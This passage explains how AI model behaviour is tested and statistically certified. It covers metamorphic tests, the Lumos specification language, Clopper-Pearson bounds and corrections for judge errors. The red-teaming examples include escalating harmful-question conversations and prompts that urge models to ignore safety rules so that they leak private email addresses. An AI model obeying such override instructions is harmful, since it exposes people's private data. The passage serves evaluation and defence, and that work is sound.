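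The automatic check is a pair of models. One estimates the probability that each text implies the other, and accepts the texts if the lower estimate is above 0.08, which is a very low threshold. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The two texts score 0.65 and so pass this test, although a model that stops classifying the review as positive may well be right.

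People reviewed a sample of these decisions and judged the label still correct for 179 of the 189 versions the check accepted (94.7 per cent). They also judged it correct for 66 of the 108 versions the check rejected. The check therefore removes many valid tests along with the invalid ones, and DistilBERT's real failure rate could be well above 1.71 per cent.

Larger models have done better on code. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B whether a reorganised program still behaved correctly. Their performance stayed similar after the researchers added comments, unused fields and other elements that don't affect the result. This is a narrow test, but the transformations are far more reliable than paraphrases because programming languages have exact rules about what a comment can do.

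Changing a file's format is also unlikely to alter its meaning. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, gave four systems the same content in four file formats, over 48,000 runs in total. The decision differed between formats in 41 per cent of cases. In one example, GPT-4o had to decide from two medical records which patient should be treated first. When the records were in a plain text file, it based its answer on the medical facts and correctly gave both patients equal priority, but when they were in a CSV table, it gave one patient priority because of the patients' jobs.

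Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than the format, since decisions also varied when the researchers repeated a run. The example is from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the study found that directing files to a more suitable format reduced inconsistent decisions by up to 44 per cent, while voting over several runs helped only a little. If chance were the main cause, voting should have helped more.

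### From a failure rate to a certificate

A failure rate describes only the tests that someone ran. To draw conclusions about untested prompts, a tester has to specify the distribution they come from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing such specifications. Testing a model against such a specification produces a statistical certificate, like the one Liu and colleagues calculated for YOLO detectors.

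In Lumos, a specification starts with a graph, which is a set of points with links between them. One example concerns conversations in which a user keeps asking for dangerous information. Each point holds a question, and links join questions with similar meanings. The program then works as follows:

1. Choose a question at random.
2. Choose a second question among those linked to it, and a third among those linked to the second, without repeats.
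3. Put the three questions to the model in one conversation.
4. Have a checker decide whether each answer is safe. The conversation passes if all three are.
5. Repeat the whole process n times, then calculate limits on the probability that a conversation passes.

Whoever writes the specification sets the probability of each choice, so the program defines an exact distribution over conversations without listing them. In one variant, the next question depends on the model's last answer. The program moves towards a more harmful question if the model complied and a milder one if it refused.

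A metamorphic relation fits the same form, because one sample can consist of several runs. In an example from Chaudhary and colleagues, two prompts differ only in whether an engineer is a man or a woman. The program adds the same random instructions to both, and the checker decides whether the two answers treat the engineer the same way.

The calculation in step 5 requires independent samples from the same distribution. Each conversation must start afresh, and the checker must not remember earlier cases or change between them. Reusing the same ten prompts a hundred times each does not give a thousand independent samples.

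### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose k of n samples pass. The observed pass rate is k/n, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives limits that are valid for any number of samples. For a 95 per cent interval:

- The lower limit is the pass rate at which k or more passes would have a probability of 2.5 per cent.
- The upper limit is the pass rate at which k or fewer passes would have a probability of 2.5 per cent.

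Often only the lower limit matters, and the whole 5 per cent can then go on that side. If all n samples pass, the calculation is simple. A model with a true pass rate of p passes every time with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 299, this is:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

A model that passes 99 per cent of the time or less has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 tests. So 299 passes without a failure support a pass rate of at least 99 per cent, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. With 298 tests, a model with a 99 per cent pass rate has just over a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The two-sided 95 per cent interval requires 368 passes without a failure to reach the same lower limit. If one test fails, the one-sided calculation requires 473 tests in total.

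The number of samples a certificate needs doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts, their length or the size of the model. This makes certificates practical for models that no solver could handle. But very high pass rates require many samples. Supporting a rate of 99.99 per cent takes about 30,000 passes without a failure.

### Driving questions and private email addresses

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. A driving simulator produced the pictures, which showed views from a car at noon, in clear weather and in heavy rain. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the share of correct answers.

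| Question | Right answer | Model | Clear | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | always yes | LLaVA | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | | Qwen | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | yes if there is a barrier | LLaVA | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | | Qwen | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | always no | LLaVA | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | | Qwen | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Each interval supposedly comes from 200 samples, but Qwen's observed rate for right turns in clear weather was 83.2 per cent. With 200 samples, 166 correct answers would give 83.0 per cent and 167 would give 83.5, so 83.2 is impossible. Getting 208 correct out of 250 would fit both the rate and the interval.

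The most dramatic result is Qwen's fall to between 3 and 10 per cent on right turns in rain, which the paper calls a catastrophic failure. In the paper's example, however, Qwen replied that a right turn was not advisable because visibility was poor. The checker looks for "yes", so it marks this cautious reply as wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on whether "possible" in the question refers to the road or to what a careful driver should do. LLaVA made a much clearer mistake when it said the road was clear and there was no need to stop, although a barrier was directly ahead.

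Two of the three questions also have the same right answer every time. A model could score 100 per cent on either one without looking at the picture, by always saying "yes" to the question about right turns or "no" to the one about buildings.

The confidence level applies to each interval separately. If the 12 intervals were independent and each had exactly a 5 per cent chance of missing the true rate, the chance that at least one missed would be 46 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence in all 12 together, each would need a confidence level of about 99.6 per cent.

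The second case study tested whether a language model would reveal private email addresses. Each prompt began with random instructions urging the model to ignore its safety rules, followed by one of ten passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, cut off just before an address. For each of 50 prompts per passage, a tool called Beaver calculated bounds on the probability, over all possible answers, that the model would not reveal a private address. Lumos then combined these into bounds for the whole distribution of prompts.

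Averaged over the ten passages, the probability of keeping the address private was between 39 and 90 per cent for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and between 52 and 76 per cent for Qwen3 with 4 billion. This is the basis for the paper's statement that Qwen3 has at least a 24 per cent chance of a leak. When the researchers instead took one answer per prompt, the interval was 94 to 99 per cent for both models. They attribute the difference to the models' default settings for choosing words, which leave out many possible answers. A certificate therefore depends on those settings as well as on the prompts. (The second interval must come from more than 50 answers, because even 50 passes out of 50 would give a lower limit of only 93 per cent.)

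### What the distribution leaves out

Like the certificates for YOLO detectors, the guarantee covers the average over a stated distribution, not the worst case. If one prompt in a million always makes a model reveal a password, the model will almost certainly pass 299 random tests.

The certified rate also depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs. Suppose a model answers the question about stopping correctly on 95 per cent of empty roads but only 40 per cent of blocked ones. The pass rate is 67.5 per cent if half the samples contain a barrier, but about 94.5 per cent if only one in a hundred does. The second distribution may be closer to ordinary driving, but its high pass rate hides the fault that causes crashes. Certifying blocked and empty roads separately would be better.

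The certificate also doesn't cover prompts that the program can never produce. Lumos fills in templates, so its prompts may be more uniform than those real users write. A developer could sample from real conversations instead, but the certificate would still apply only while people keep asking similar questions.

### How errors by the checker shift the bound

Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the checker's accuracy, and treat designing better checkers as a separate problem. But if we know the checker's error rates, we can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw pass rate is generally biased when a model is the judge, and estimates the judge's errors from cases that people have also labelled.

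Let θ be the true failure rate. Let h be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and a the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is then:

r = hθ + a(1 − θ).

Solving for the true failure rate gives:

θ = (r − a) / (h − a).

In the earlier example, the judge flagged none of 299 answers, which limits the share of flagged answers to 1 per cent. If the judge never flags a good answer (a = 0), the limit on the share of real failures is 1 per cent divided by h.

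| Share of failures the judge catches | Certified pass rate after 299 passes | Passes needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 299 |
| 80% | 98.75% | 373 |
| 50% | 98% | 598 |
| 20% | 95% | 1,497 |

Wrongly flagged answers have the opposite effect. Suppose the judge flags 30 of 1,000 answers. At one-sided 95 per cent confidence, at most 4.05 per cent of all answers would be flagged. If the judge catches 80 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good answers, the true failure rate is at most:

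(0.0405 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 2.6 per cent.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to convert a limit on real failures into a limit on flagged answers. With this judge, a 1 per cent limit on real failures becomes a 2.8 per cent limit on flagged answers.

These corrections assume that we know h and a exactly. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of good answers instead of 2, the limit on real failures rises from 2.6 to 3.9 per cent. If it flags 3 per cent, the limit falls to 1.4 per cent. Measuring a this precisely takes many human labels. For example, if the judge flags 4 of 200 answers that people consider good, the 95 per cent interval for a runs from 0.5 to 5 per cent. At the upper end, false alarms could account for all 30 flagged answers. Measuring h is even harder for a model that rarely fails, because people must first find enough real failures to see how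 many the judge misses.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which makes the estimated failure rate more stable when human labels are scarce, but slightly biased. The human labels may also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with people measures its agreement with them, and that the people's errors carry over into the corrected result.

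Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that no panel of judges was significantly more accurate than the most accurate single judge in any of four conditions. In one comparison, a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer as a separate judge in 73 of the 84 cases where that judge was confident but wrong.

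A judge's error rates also depend on the text it evaluates. A judge that reliably spots failures in short, clumsy answers may miss them in long, fluent ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates measured on one AI agent's work cannot in general be applied to another's. It recommends correcting a result only where the human-labelled cases cover the kind of work under test, and otherwise reporting a range. A developer who upgrades a model may therefore need new human labels before the old checker can certify anything about the new model.
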